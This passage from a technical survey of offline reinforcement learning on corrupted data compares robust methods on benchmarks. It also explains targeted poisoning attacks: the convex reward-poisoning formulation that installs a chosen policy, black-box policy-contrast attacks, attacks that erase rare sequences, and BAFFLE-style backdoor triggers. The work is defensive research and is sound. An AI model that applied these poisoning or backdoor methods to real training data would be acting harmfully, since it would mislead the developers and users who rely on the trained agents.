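| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Arm 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.43 | Arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.39 | Arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.17 | Arm 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
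| 0.45 | 0 | 0 | Either | 0 or 0.5 | 0 or 0.5 |

The learner switches arms when the corruption level it assumes reaches about 0.056. Assuming 0.06 does no harm here, even though it is well below the true level of 0.1, but if the learner assumes 0.05, it loses as much as if it had assumed no corruption. From 0.45 upward, the learner has no reason, based on the log, to prefer either arm.

When the assumed level is too low, the penalty no longer bounds the estimation error, so the lemma that limits the loss does not apply. In the earlier example of uncertainty weighting, a total corruption of ζ = 100 could shift the average of a pair with 400 records by 0.25. A learner that assumed ζ = 10 would subtract only the 0.1 that covers sampling noise, so it could overvalue the pair by 0.15.

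Loose penalties give some protection against this mistake. Suppose an adversary uses its whole budget of ε to forge records of an action that nobody tried, in a linear problem with 20 features. Ignoring constants and noise, the square-root penalty of Zhang and colleagues is 4.1H if the learner assumes the correct ε, 1.7H if it assumes a tenth of it and 0.57H if it assumes a hundredth. A penalty above H rules the action out, so the method would stop this attack even if the learner underestimated ε tenfold. But the looseness also weakens the method's guarantee when the assumed ε is correct.

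A learner that assumes too much corruption rejects good actions that are rare in the log. Suppose a hospital's log contains only two treatments, a standard one with an average reward of 0.6 and a newer one with an average of 0.9. If the learner assumes ε is 1%, the newer treatment needs about 3.2% of the records before its lower bound exceeds the standard treatment's. If it assumes 5%, the newer treatment needs about 14%. If the log is in fact clean and the newer treatment has 10% of the records, a learner that assumes 5% chooses the standard treatment, and the average reward per patient is 0.3 lower than it could have been.

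For the weighted method of Ye and colleagues, the corruption term in the guarantee grows in proportion to the assumed ζ, even if the true ζ is zero, so overestimating ζ weakens the guarantee.

### How online learners escape

An online learner can retry arm 1, just as it could retry the disputed pair in the lower bound. If it divides 10,000 trials equally between the two arms and an adversary alters 10% of them, the observed rewards from arm 1 will average at least 0.8 if its true reward is always 1, and at most 0.2 if its true reward is always 0.

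Earlier in 2021, the same four researchers studied the online problem in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). Their adversary sees each action and its outcome before replacing the reward and next state, in up to a fraction ε of the episodes. Their algorithms do not need ε as an input. When corrupted rewards stay bounded, natural policy gradient, a standard method that repeatedly runs a policy and improves it, comes within order √ε of the optimum. A version that filters the data tolerates unbounded rewards and comes within order ε^(1/4).

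These results require an exploration policy that reaches the states and actions a good policy visits, as trying each arm equally often does in the bandit. Without one, online learning is much harder. The best method Zhang and colleagues knew of could handle only a corrupted fraction of order 1/√T over T episodes, although it did not need to know that fraction.

A different approach runs several learners, each with its own assumed corruption level. Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, consider any single assumed level risky because a high one adds regret and a low one may underestimate the corruption. Their method picks one learner at random to run in each episode. Comparing the learners' rewards can reveal a learner whose assumed level is too low.

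For problems with a small table of states and actions, the method's regret is of order √T + C, where C is the total corruption, which the method is not given. With T = 10,000 and C = 50, that is 150, while an earlier bound of order √T + C² gives 2,600. The adversary is weaker than the one in the policy-gradient paper, because it must choose each episode's corruption before seeing what the learner does. In linear problems, the computationally efficient version of the method has a larger regret of √((1 + C)T), or about 714 with the same numbers.

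An offline learner can also compute one policy for each assumed level, but it cannot run them to see which is best. In the suspicious bandit, the learner chooses arm 1 if it assumes ε = 0 and arm 2 if it assumes ε = 0.1. If it compares the two policies on the log, arm 1 scores 1 and arm 2 scores 0.5, whether or not the records are forged. Holding back part of the log for validation does not help, since a random tenth of it would contain about a tenth of the forged records.

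### How the level is set in practice

Ye and colleagues suggest two ways to set the constant α, which controls how strongly their method reduces the weight of uncertain records. In theory, α is proportional to 1/ζ, where ζ is the corruption level. If ζ is unknown, the user can set α to order 1/√n for n trajectories, which amounts to assuming that ζ is of order √n.

Preparing for a ζ of order √n by default does not change the rate at which the loss shrinks as the log grows.

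But the default protects against only a small amount of corruption. For 10,000 trajectories, √n is 100, which corresponds to 100 records with the largest possible gap. If each trajectory has 100 steps, that is 0.01% of the log. With a million trajectories, the tolerated share falls to 0.001%. An adversary who corrupts a fixed fraction of the records will exceed the limit once the log is large enough, so the default is consistent with the impossibility theorem.

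In their experiments, Ye and colleagues instead tuned the weighting. They corrupted logs from each of three simulated locomotion tasks in four ways and tuned the settings separately, because corruption affects some tasks more than others. They tried five values between 0.2 and 1.0 for the strength of the weighting and two values for the strength of the pessimistic penalty.

Their estimates of ζ ranged from about 9,000 to 6 million. The logs contained roughly 300,000 to a million transitions, and in every case ζ was at least 16 times the square root of the number of transitions. The comparison is rough, because they estimated ζ by multiplying the number of altered records by the size of the alteration, without rescaling rewards as the theory does. Still, the experiments appear to lie far outside the range the default covers.

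The tuned values do not follow ζ closely either, so a user who knew ζ could not have used it to choose the right weighting. In theory, more corruption calls for stronger weighting. But in Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, the case with the largest ζ received the weakest weighting, 0.3, and the other three received 0.5. In Hopper, a one-legged robot, two cases had the same estimated ζ of about 20,000, but the chosen weightings were 0.7 and 1.0.

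### Does tuning bring in clean information?

Ye and colleagues evaluated each trained policy by running it in the uncorrupted simulator and averaging its returns. They describe no separate data for choosing the settings. If they used the same returns to choose them, they relied on clean interaction with the environment, which offline learning excludes by definition.

In the suspicious bandit, someone who trains one policy with ε = 0 and another with ε = 0.1, then tries each a few times in the real environment, will pick the right one in both worlds. This procedure uses more than the log, so the impossibility theorem does not apply to it. A benchmark result obtained this way shows that some setting of the method works well, but not that a user could have found that setting from the corrupted log alone.

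The conclusion of the 2023 paper lists offline learning with an unknown corruption level as an open problem. Tran and colleagues' 2025 method for single-policy coverage still takes the corruption level ε as an input.

A small amount of trusted information could replace that input in simple cases. Suppose arm 1 has 20% of the log and averages 0.75, while ε is 0.1. Its true mean is 0.75 if the log is clean, but could be as low as 0.25 if half of its records are forged. By Hoeffding's inequality, 24 fresh trials of the arm are enough to tell these two means apart with an error probability of at most 5%. If the original records still exist, checking five randomly chosen records of arm 1 against them would miss the forgery about 3% of the time. The number of trials or checks needed does not depend on the size of the log.

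To choose which records to check, a user could compute policies for several assumed levels of corruption and look at where their actions differ. In a problem with many steps and states, there may be many such differences, and new trials would have to reach the states where they occur. Trials may also be unacceptable. If arm 1 is a treatment whose good results someone invented, running 24 trials would mean giving it to 24 patients.

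## How do neural offline methods fare on corrupted benchmarks?

Most of the guarantees so far apply to linear models or to algorithms that are too slow for large problems. Practitioners usually train neural networks, which researchers test by corrupting the logs of simulated robots. Some pessimistic methods that are among the best on clean data score close to zero on corrupted logs, while methods that imitate the better actions in the log keep much of their performance. But most of the corruption in these tests is random noise, and even the adversarial attacks aren't tailored to the method being tested.

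### The usual test

Most of these studies use D4RL, a public collection of offline datasets from simulators. The standard tasks use the Walker2d and Hopper robots from the previous section and HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot. Experimenters often choose the "medium-replay" datasets, which contain the transitions that an agent recorded during its training.

The experimenter picks a share of the transitions at random, alters one field in each, trains a policy on the result and runs it in the unaltered simulator. Scores usually run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert. In their main tests, Yang and colleagues altered 30% of the transitions as follows:

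| Field | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | Add noise of up to one standard deviation in each dimension | Within the same range, find a state where the recorded action has a low estimated value |
| Action | Add noise in the same way | Find a nearby action with a low estimated value |
| Reward | Replace it with a random number between −30 and 30 | Reverse its sign |
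| Next state | Add noise in the same way | Find a nearby state with a low estimated value |

The estimated values come from an EDAC agent pretrained on clean data. The experimenters search for each altered state or action with 100 small gradient steps.

The adversarial changes can mislead a learner in opposite directions. A false next state makes a good action appear to lead to a bad state, while a false action makes a worse action look good by attaching the original action's good outcome to it.

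### Ensembles that collapsed

In 2023, the leading pessimistic methods for these tasks used ensembles. EDAC, MSG and SAC-N each train several networks to estimate an action's value, then lower that estimate where the networks disagree.

Ye and colleagues found that a small amount of corruption could make some neural offline methods fail. On Walker2d, they added noise of up to half a standard deviation to the next states in 10% of the transitions. EDAC and SAC-N then earned average returns of about −3, while MSG earned 2,123. On HalfCheetah, however, EDAC and SAC-N both earned over 7,100 after the researchers replaced 20% of the rewards with random numbers.

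In some runs, EDAC and SAC-N improved at first, then deteriorated. Ye and colleagues suggest that the errors need time to accumulate because each update builds on earlier value estimates. Stopping early might have helped, but someone who has only the corrupted dataset cannot tell when the true return peaks.

UWMSG applies uncertainty weighting to MSG with an ensemble of ten networks. It divides each record's weight by σ², capped at 100, so a record can lose up to 99% of its weight. The usual pessimistic penalty still applies to the actions the policy proposes.

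Over 12 combinations of task and corruption, UWMSG had an average return of 2,212.8, 104% higher than MSG's 1,083.6. However, these are raw returns, and HalfCheetah, whose returns are much larger than those of the other robots, accounts for about two-thirds of the gain. On Walker2d and Hopper alone, UWMSG averaged about 1,583 and MSG about 1,037, a gain of 53%.

UWMSG also remained weak under several adversarial corruptions. On HalfCheetah, its return was 7,300 under random reward corruption but 1,017 under adversarial reward corruption. On Hopper, it earned 751 with adversarially corrupted rewards and 931 with adversarially corrupted next states, compared with more than 2,000 when either was corrupted randomly.

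Yang and colleagues compared more methods and corrupted all four fields. Averaging their scores over the three robots gives:

| Method | State noise | Action noise | Random rewards | Next-state noise | All random | All adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 21.5 | 25.7 | 23.8 | 23.8 | 23.7 | 20.5 |
| EDAC | 1.0 | 77.1 | 15.2 | 0.7 | 23.5 | 21.7 |
| MSG | 2.1 | 38.3 | 20.3 | 7.2 | 17.0 | 13.7 |
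| UWMSG | 5.0 | 65.7 | 55.6 | 9.6 | 34.0 | 20.0 |
| IQL | 33.5 | 63.3 | 59.1 | 18.6 | 43.6 | 33.1 |
| Decision Transformer | 51.1 | 20.7 | 60.9 | 51.1 | 46.0 | 42.7 |
| RIQL | 39.4 | 72.7 | 70.5 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 56.2 |

EDAC scored highest under action noise but almost zero under state or next-state noise, so its average of 23.5 is not representative of either case. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) was robust to noise in the states, actions and rewards but not in the next states, where it scored 1.3 on Hopper.

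Behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions without regard to reward, lost only 0.4% on average under random corruption. Two of the four types of corruption, in rewards and next states, could not affect it because it never reads them. Its score fell by about 10% under state noise and rose by about 8% under action noise, and these changes nearly cancel in the average. When an adversary altered the logged actions, the method's average score fell by half, to 11.6.

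### Why weighted imitation resists corruption

IQL keeps most of the stability of copying but favours the better actions. It trains three networks together:

1. Q(s,a) learns to predict r + γV(s'). The discount factor γ, here 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less.
2. V(s) learns from the Q-values of the logged actions, with a squared error that counts underestimates more than overestimates (0.7 against 0.3). This puts V above the average logged action.
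3. The policy imitates each logged action with weight exp(β(Q − V)), where β controls how strongly it favours good actions.

Corruption can change these weights, but the policy still learns only from actions in the log. An ensemble method like MSG instead adjusts its policy towards the action with the highest penalised value, which favours actions whose values are overestimated.

Suppose a log contains two actions equally often in some state, with true values of 0.7 and 0.3. Corruption raises the worse action's estimated value from 0.3 to 0.8. The true expected value of each learner's choice is then:

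| Learner | Clean log | Corrupted log | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure imitation, β = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 1 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Weighted imitation, β = 3 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| Highest estimated value | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

A larger β yields a higher return on clean data but a larger drop in return when the data is corrupted. Yang and colleagues used β = 3 throughout.

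They also tested which part of IQL protects it from corruption, by corrupting each field in 10% of the Hopper and Walker2d transitions. Removing the asymmetric value learning of step 2 lowered the scores. Keeping it but replacing weighted imitation with a policy trained to maximise the Q-function brought the score nearly to zero, well below behaviour cloning.

### What the IQL theorem guarantees

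Yang and colleagues proved a bound on how much return IQL loses by training on N corrupted records instead of clean ones. Apart from two imitation errors, which normally shrink as the dataset grows, the loss is at most

(2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(Mζ/N),

where R is the largest absolute reward and M measures coverage. The corruption level ζ differs from the earlier definition. For each record, it includes twice the largest possible change in the Bellman backup. It also includes the logarithm of the largest ratio, in either direction, between an action's frequency in the corrupted log and its probability under the policy that collected the clean data. This second part allows for altered states and actions.

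The theorem makes two main assumptions. First, M must be finite, which means that the clean data cover the policy IQL would imitate without corruption, and the corrupted data cover the policy it imitates with corruption. Second, the proof assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function despite the corruption. This second assumption is strong, because corrupted next states cause IQL's value learning to fail.

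As with the earlier bounds, the corruption term shrinks to zero only if ζ grows more slowly than N. The bound measures loss relative to IQL trained on clean data, not the best policy, so a small loss does not guarantee a good policy.

The bound is also too loose to explain the benchmark scores. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, the largest possible return is 100 and the corruption term is 20,000 × √(Mζ/N). This term is below 100 only if Mζ/N is below 0.0025%. Even with M = 1, changing the reward by 1 in one of every 80,000 records would reach that limit.

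The bound becomes infinite if a forged record shows an action that the clean policy never takes in that state, because the ratio of frequencies then has a zero in the denominator. In continuous control, the ratio is a problem even for clean logs. An exact state rarely occurs twice, and when it occurs only once, every action except the recorded one has a frequency of zero.

### Three changes to IQL

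Robust IQL, or RIQL, is Yang and colleagues' attempt to fix IQL's weakness against corrupted next states. It makes three changes.

RIQL's simplest change to IQL is to normalise each dimension of the states and next states by its mean and standard deviation over the whole dataset. Earlier work had found little benefit from this on clean data, but it helped IQL in most of the corrupted settings.

RIQL also replaces the squared error in Q-learning with the Huber loss. For a prediction error x, the loss is x²/(2δ) when |x| is at most δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise. With δ = 1, an error of 100 shifts the estimate no more than an error of 1, whereas under squared error it would shift it 100 times as much. Yang and colleagues found that corrupted next states produce many extreme targets, because the value network has to evaluate states unlike any the robot visited. Corrupted rewards had much less effect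 on the shape of the target distribution.

The proof that the Huber loss recovers the right values assumes that the errors average to zero. This assumption fits random noise better than a deliberate shift in one direction. In the coin-flip example, where an attacker changed 10% of the rewards from 0 to 1, no prediction error exceeds 1. With δ = 1, the Huber loss gives the same estimate as squared error, so the estimate still moves from 0.5 to 0.6.

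The third change is to how RIQL makes its value estimates pessimistic. Standard IQL trains two Q-networks and uses the lower estimate. This helps against most corruptions, but under corrupted next states, repeatedly taking the minimum drives the values steadily downward. RIQL instead trains K networks and uses the α-quantile of their estimates, which for K = 5 and α = 0.25 is the second lowest. Records on which the networks' estimates differ get lower values, and the policy imitates them less.

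With noisy next states, RIQL scored 78.2 on Walker2d, compared with 17.7 for IQL, and 51.5 on Hopper, compared with 1.3. RIQL took only about 6% longer to train. Yang and colleagues also corrupted all four fields together and removed RIQL's changes to IQL one at a time. Performance fell most when they removed the Huber loss.

The gains extend to AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must navigate a maze and gets a reward only for reaching the goal. With corruption in 20% of the transitions, and weaker noise on the states, RIQL averaged 34.5 and IQL 19.4. Behaviour cloning, EDAC and the Decision Transformer scored zero.

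### When wrong rewards do little harm

In 2023, Li and colleagues found that offline methods can perform well even when the rewards are wrong. According to Yang and colleagues, they attributed this to biases in the datasets. For example, if episodes end when a robot falls, most of the log shows upright robots. A learner that stays close to the logged behaviour may then keep walking whatever the recorded rewards are.

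This protection would be weaker if the log covered falling as thoroughly as walking. It also depends on the size of the errors. Yang and colleagues drew their random rewards from −30 to 30 because smaller random changes did little damage. For comparison, a return of 7,300 on HalfCheetah over 1,000 steps averages about 7 per step.

The adversarial reward test is also milder than its name suggests. Suppose an attacker picks a share p of the records at random and multiplies their rewards by −k. The average reward for any state and action then changes from r to

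(1 − p(1 + k)) × r.

In the main test, p = 0.3 and k = 1, so every average reward shrinks to 0.4 of its true value. The best policy stays the best because all expected returns shrink by the same factor. Ye and colleagues used larger multipliers on fewer records, which shrank average rewards to 0.2 of their true value for HalfCheetah and Walker2d and 0.4 for Hopper. The ranking of policies reverses only when p(1 + k) exceeds 1, which for sign changes (k = 1) means altering more than half of the records.

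The harm in these tests therefore comes from noise. Yang and colleagues also tried k = 2, which at p = 0.3 multiplies the average reward by 0.1. A learner would need about 36 times as many records as with k = 1 to estimate an average reward with the same relative accuracy. IQL's score on Walker2d fell from 73.5 to 22.9, while RIQL's fell only from 85.0 to 81.1. But on Hopper, RIQL's score fell from 65.8 to 35.5.

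An attacker who chose which records to alter could do more damage by altering the same number. Reversing the sign of every reward for one action makes that action's average reward −r instead of 0.4r and leaves the rest of the log looking normal.

### Sequence models, data repair and other optimisers

The Decision Transformer's scores in the table suggest a different approach, which is to predict each action from a history of the trajectory so that one bad reading matters less. Under state noise it averaged 51.1, ahead of RIQL's 39.4, but under action noise it averaged only 20.7. Its scores under state and next-state corruption are identical because it stores whole trajectories, in which each next state is the following state.

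The Robust Decision Transformer (Xu, Yang, Qiu and others, 2025) adapts the Decision Transformer to corrupted trajectories. ADG (Liu, Yang, Xu and others, 2025) tries to repair the dataset before learning starts. According to Xu and Chen, it uses a diffusion model, a network that generates data by removing noise step by step, to recover the clean distribution from the corrupted data. They consider the approach promising but note that it adds a processing step and more computation. It seems best suited to visible noise, since a forged record that resembles genuine ones contains little noise to remove.

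Xu and Chen changed only the optimiser, using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM first moves a network's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the error fastest, then computes the gradient there and applies it to the original weights. Training therefore favours solutions that still fit well after small changes to the weights. Xu and Chen suspect that corruption creates solutions that fit poorly after such changes. They applied SAM only to the value network V, after finding that this worked best in one HalfCheetah test.

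They tested corrupted states and a mixture of corrupted states, actions and rewards, with 30% of the log altered each time. The average scores were:

| Corruption | IQL | IQL with SAM | RIQL | RIQL with SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SAM looks useful for IQL, but the evidence that it helps RIQL is weak. Xu and Chen describe the improvement as consistent, which holds for IQL but not for RIQL, whose score fell in 4 of the 12 settings. Nearly half of IQL's gain under adversarial corruption comes from the Hopper mixture, where the score rose from 16 to 55 with a standard deviation of 28 over three runs.

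*CAWR* (Hu, 2025) applies robust losses to the policy step of methods like IQL. When a policy outputs a single action, weighted imitation with squared error trains it to output the weighted average of the logged actions. If there are ten equally weighted actions, nine at 0.2 and one at −1, that average is 0.08. With absolute error, the policy would output the median, 0.2. *CAWR* offers several such losses and also replays records with higher estimated advantage, Q − V, more often.

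Hu uses "corruption" to mean poor actions in an accurate log, so CAWR's gains over IQL on standard D4RL datasets are not evidence that it resists altered records. Replaying high-advantage records could even make results worse when some records are forged, because a false high reward makes a bad action look good.

The same distinction matters for *Drift Q-Learning* (2026), which uses OGBench, a newer collection of tasks. The experiment replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones during data collection. If the robot performs these random actions, the log is still accurate but shows worse behaviour. The paper's method, DriftQL, had the highest success rate at every level on a cube-handling task. On a maze task, the older method ReBRAC did better than DriftQL at 20% and 30% but worse at 40%.

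*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) reuses Yang and colleagues' random changes to states and next states for learning that continues after the offline phase. It also adds adversarial changes to the dynamics during online training.

### How much the scores can show

The improvement from IQL to RIQL under next-state noise is too large to dismiss as chance, and is good evidence that limiting the influence of extreme targets helps when a sensor or logging system adds large random errors. Smaller differences deserve less confidence. Under random state noise, RIQL averaged 39.4 and IQL 33.5 in Yang and colleagues' experiments. When Xu and Chen ran both methods with the original settings, RIQL averaged 33.5 and IQL 34.7.

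Tuning adds to this uncertainty. Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of K, α and δ and chose separate settings for each robot and each corrupted field. On Hopper under random corruption, δ was 0.1 for states and actions but 1.0 for rewards and next states. A user would have to know which field was corrupted to choose the same settings.

Picking the best of many noisy results also exaggerates performance. If all 24 combinations were equally good and each score had a standard error of 4 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. This bias could explain a gap of 6 points under state noise, but not a gap of 50 or 60 points under next-state noise.

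The attacker in the adversarial tests has much less freedom than under ε-contamination, because it alters only a random selection of records, one field at a time and within a fixed range. Yang and colleagues always computed the attack against an EDAC agent trained on clean data, whichever method they were evaluating. Ye and colleagues computed their next-state attacks against MSG on two of the robots, so MSG faced an attack designed for it in those tests. They tested UWMSG on the same altered data, without redesigning the attack to get around UWMSG's weights.

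Even a fixed attack can defeat RIQL if it is allowed to make larger changes. When Yang and colleagues raised the limit on adversarial changes to the actions from one standard deviation to two, RIQL's score on Walker2d fell from 66.1 to 7.9. No method they tested scored above 10.

The benchmarks also use far more corruption than a careful attacker might need. Corrupting 30% of the Walker2d log's roughly 300,000 transitions means changing about 90,000, while the invented-coverage example in the first section needed only about 165 forged records. A method that averages out 90,000 random errors may still be misled by 165 forged records that are consistent with one another. Ensemble disagreement will not expose them if every network learns the same false value.

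A stronger test would let the attacker choose which records to alter, compute the changes against RIQL itself, and start with a limit of a few hundred altered records. Neither Ye and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues ran such a test. Xu and Chen likewise altered a fixed 30% of the log, using a baseline agent's value estimates.

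## What have targeted attacks on offline datasets achieved?

In the previous section's benchmarks, the attacker altered randomly chosen records. In other studies, the attacker chooses which records to alter, and some of these studies report large drops in performance from changes to only 1% of the data. The attacker may want the learner to adopt a particular policy or to collect as little reward as possible. Other attackers plant a backdoor, so that the learned policy behaves normally until a particular signal appears.

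### Installing a chosen policy

*Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2019) treated the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker has the full dataset, knows exactly how the victim learns, and can change any reward by any amount, but cannot change states or actions. The victim estimates average rewards and transition probabilities from the dataset, then picks the best policy for the estimated model, without pessimism.

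The attacker chooses a target policy π† and looks for the poisoned rewards r that are closest to the original rewards r⁰:

minimise ‖r − r⁰‖, subject to

1. R̂(s,a) = the average poisoned reward recorded for (s,a)
2. Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s'|s,a) Q(s', π†(s')), summed over next states s'
3. Q(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q(s,a) + m for every state s and every other action a.

Here P̂ is the victim's estimate of the transition probabilities, γ is the discount factor and m is a small margin that rules out ties. The size of the change, ‖r − r⁰‖, can be the sum of the absolute changes or the square root of the sum of their squares.

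The attacker already knows which action should come out best in each state, so line 2 uses that action's value instead of the usual maximum over actions in the next state, which would make the problem hard. The attack doesn't affect P̂, because P̂ depends only on the recorded states and actions. All the constraints are therefore linear, the problem is convex, and a standard solver can find the optimal solution.

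A solution always exists if every state-action pair appears in the log. For example, the attacker can set the reward to (1 − γ)m for every target action and −γm for every other action, which gives the target actions a Q-value of m and the others 0. Limiting rewards to a plausible range would not prevent this, because m can be tiny and adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

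### The smallest change with two actions

Ma and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, "stay" and "move". The log has one record of each state-action pair. Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so the best policy is to always stay. The attacker wants the agent to always move, with a margin of 1.

Both states have the same value, so the two actions differ only in their immediate reward. Moving currently gives 1 less reward than staying and has to give 1 more, a shift of 2 in each state. Splitting this shift equally between the state's two records minimizes the sum of squared changes. The reward for staying falls from 1 to 0, and the reward for moving rises from 0 to 1. Across both states, four rewards each change by 1, so the square root of the summed squared changes is √4 = 2.

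Some attacks need far fewer changes when coverage is uneven. Suppose a log of a single decision has 900 records of action A, with an average reward of 0.7, and 100 records of action B, with an average of 0.3. All rewards are 0 or 1. To put B ahead by 0.1, the attacker has to shift the difference between the averages by 0.5. The attacker could do this by changing 450 of A's rewards from 1 to 0, or by changing only 50 of B's from 0 to 1, which is 5% of the log and half of B's records.

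Pessimism does not stop this attack. With the 95% intervals from the first section, B's lower bound would be 0.664, above A's 0.655. If B had only 10 records, its lower bound could not exceed 0.57 and the attack would fail.

In one of Ma and colleagues' grid-world experiments, the attack altered the rewards so that the agent took a different route. The change had a size of 2.64, compared with 21.61 for the original rewards by the same measure. In another experiment, a change of size 0.38 to rewards of size 11.09 sent the agent to a different goal.

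### Why the attack also works on a linear controller

Ma and colleagues also attacked a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard controller for systems whose next state is a linear function of the current state and action. The controller minimises a cost that is quadratic in both. Its best action is always a linear function of the state, a = Ks + k, so the attacker can install only policies of this form that are optimal for some quadratic cost.

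The equations that link K and k to the cost are nonlinear when K and k are unknown, but they become linear in the remaining unknowns once the attacker fixes K and k at their target values. Fixing the target policy removed the maximum in the tabular problem in the same way. The victim's estimate of the cost still complicates the attack, because it is itself the solution to a constrained optimisation problem. Ma and colleagues replaced that problem with stricter conditions that make the attacker's problem convex, although the resulting attack may change the data more than necessary.

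A test of the attack used a simulated vehicle and a log of 400 records. The policy learned from the unaltered data drives the vehicle to the origin, but the attacker wanted it to stop at a different point. The victim learned exactly the target policy. The changes to the rewards had a total size of 0.73, about 0.6% of the original rewards' total size of 112.94.

### Lowering the return without knowing the learner

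Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack Against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the tabular attack does not suit modern offline methods, because it assumes that the victim can find the globally best policy. Their attacker also has the full log and changes only rewards, but doesn't know which algorithm the victim uses. (*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) studies attacks on human preference labels instead of rewards.)

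The "policy contrast" attack relies on the learner's pessimism. The attacker assumes that any good offline learner will find nearly the best policy that the data cover, and therefore makes a bad policy within the data look good and several good ones look bad. To find these policies, the attacker trains on the data with a different algorithm from the victim's.

Xu and colleagues limited the change to any one reward and the sum of all the changes, but not the number of altered records. They set both limits to the values needed to reverse the signs of a random 30% of the rewards. Random reversal at that rate leaves the best policy unchanged, as the previous section showed. They also tried an older attack from online learning, which promotes a randomly chosen policy.

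The victims in the main test were IQL and two other offline methods. CQL lowers the estimated values of actions outside the log, and TD3+BC combines value learning with imitation. Their scores were:

| Log and learner | Clean | Random reversal | Policy contrast | Promoting a random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium-expert, TD3+BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 89.0 |
| Hopper medium-expert, TD3+BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 88.2 |
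| HalfCheetah medium-replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.7 |
| Walker2d medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Walker2d medium-replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | 60.2 |
| Hopper medium-replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 86.1 |

Random reversal did serious harm only on Hopper medium-replay. In the other five cases, it lowered the score by about 3 points on average, compared with about 20 for policy contrast, so the choice of which data to alter clearly mattered.

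But policy contrast was not always the strongest attack. On HalfCheetah, promoting a random policy almost destroyed IQL's performance, while policy contrast lowered its score by only 6.5 points. These scores therefore do not show the most damage possible within the budget, and a learner that performs well under one attack may fail under another.

Changing rewards also has limited effect when a log contains little bad behaviour to copy. On Walker2d medium, CQL still scored 67.7 after Xu and colleagues reversed every reward in the log. In a separate test on Hopper medium-expert, policy contrast harmed all four learners, but AWAC much less than the others. AWAC, like IQL, trains its policy by weighted imitation, so this result fits the earlier evidence that weighted imitation resists false rewards.

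### Erasing rare sequences

An attacker can leave the rewards unchanged and remove the examples that a good policy needs. A driving log, for instance, is mostly straight driving, with only a few turns. *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou, Man and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that finds the rarest short sequences of decisions in a log and slightly alters their states and actions so that they resemble common ones.

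They motivate this with a coverage ratio much like the tabular κ. If a good policy takes each action in a sequence of l actions at most C times as often as the log does, it can follow the whole sequence up to Cˡ times as often, which is 243 times for C = 3 and l = 5. The ratio appears in an upper bound on the learner's error, so it explains why rare sequences are a promising target but doesn't prove that actual losses grow exponentially.

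Zhou and colleagues tested an attack that altered 1% of the data and changed each value by at most about 5% of its original magnitude. They used it against CQL, behaviour cloning, and two other offline methods, BCQ and BEAR, on the three simulated robots and a driving simulator, CARLA. Returns fell by 83% on average, and by 90% when the attacker first trained an agent on the clean log and used that agent's internal features to group similar decisions. CQL's return on Walker2d, for example, fell from 3,132 to 438 with the basic attack and to 263 with the stronger one.

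Here, small changes to 1% of the data lowered behaviour cloning's score on Walker2d by 86%. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, much larger noise in 30% of the states lowered its score by only about 10%. Copying would not normally be so sensitive to a few slightly altered examples, so this result needs independent replication.

Lost coverage may not explain all of the damage, because deleting the rare sequences did less harm than altering them. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the altered records also distort what the learner picks up about common behaviour.

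Attackers who could see only 1% of the log still cut CQL's return on Walker2d by 70%. The poisoning rate in these tests is presumably a percentage of the data the attacker can see, since an attacker with access to 1% of a log could not alter 5% of it. If so, altering only about 0.01% of the whole log caused the 70% loss.

### Backdoors and triggers

A developer who tests a trained agent before using it may notice a low return. A backdoor can escape such a test because the agent behaves normally until it encounters the trigger. In the scenario described in *BAFFLE* (Gong, Yang and colleagues, 2022), an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset. A developer trains an agent on it, finds that the agent works well and deploys it, after which the attacker presents the trigger.

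BAFFLE replaced 10% of each log with fabricated records in which a bad action earns a high reward whenever the trigger is present. The trigger was a particular combination of velocity readings for the robots and a small white patch in the camera image for the driving task. The attacker trained an agent on the log to find bad actions, but did not need access to the environment or knowledge of the victim's algorithm.

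Gong and colleagues tested nine offline learners on four tasks. The percentages in the table are averages over all nine learners. The returns for CQL and IQL are from poisoned agents without and with the trigger, which lasted 20 consecutive steps.

| Task | Normal performance lost to poisoning | Further loss with trigger | CQL return | IQL return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 9.6% | 63.2% | 3,075 → 1,951 | 3,570 → 858 |
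| HalfCheetah | 0.3% | 53.9% | 4,700 → 1,710 | 4,451 → 1,586 |
| Walker2d | 3.0% | 64.7% | 3,507 → 1,656 | 1,629 → 724 |
| Driving | 0.7% | 47.4% | 419 → 216 | 420 → 379 |

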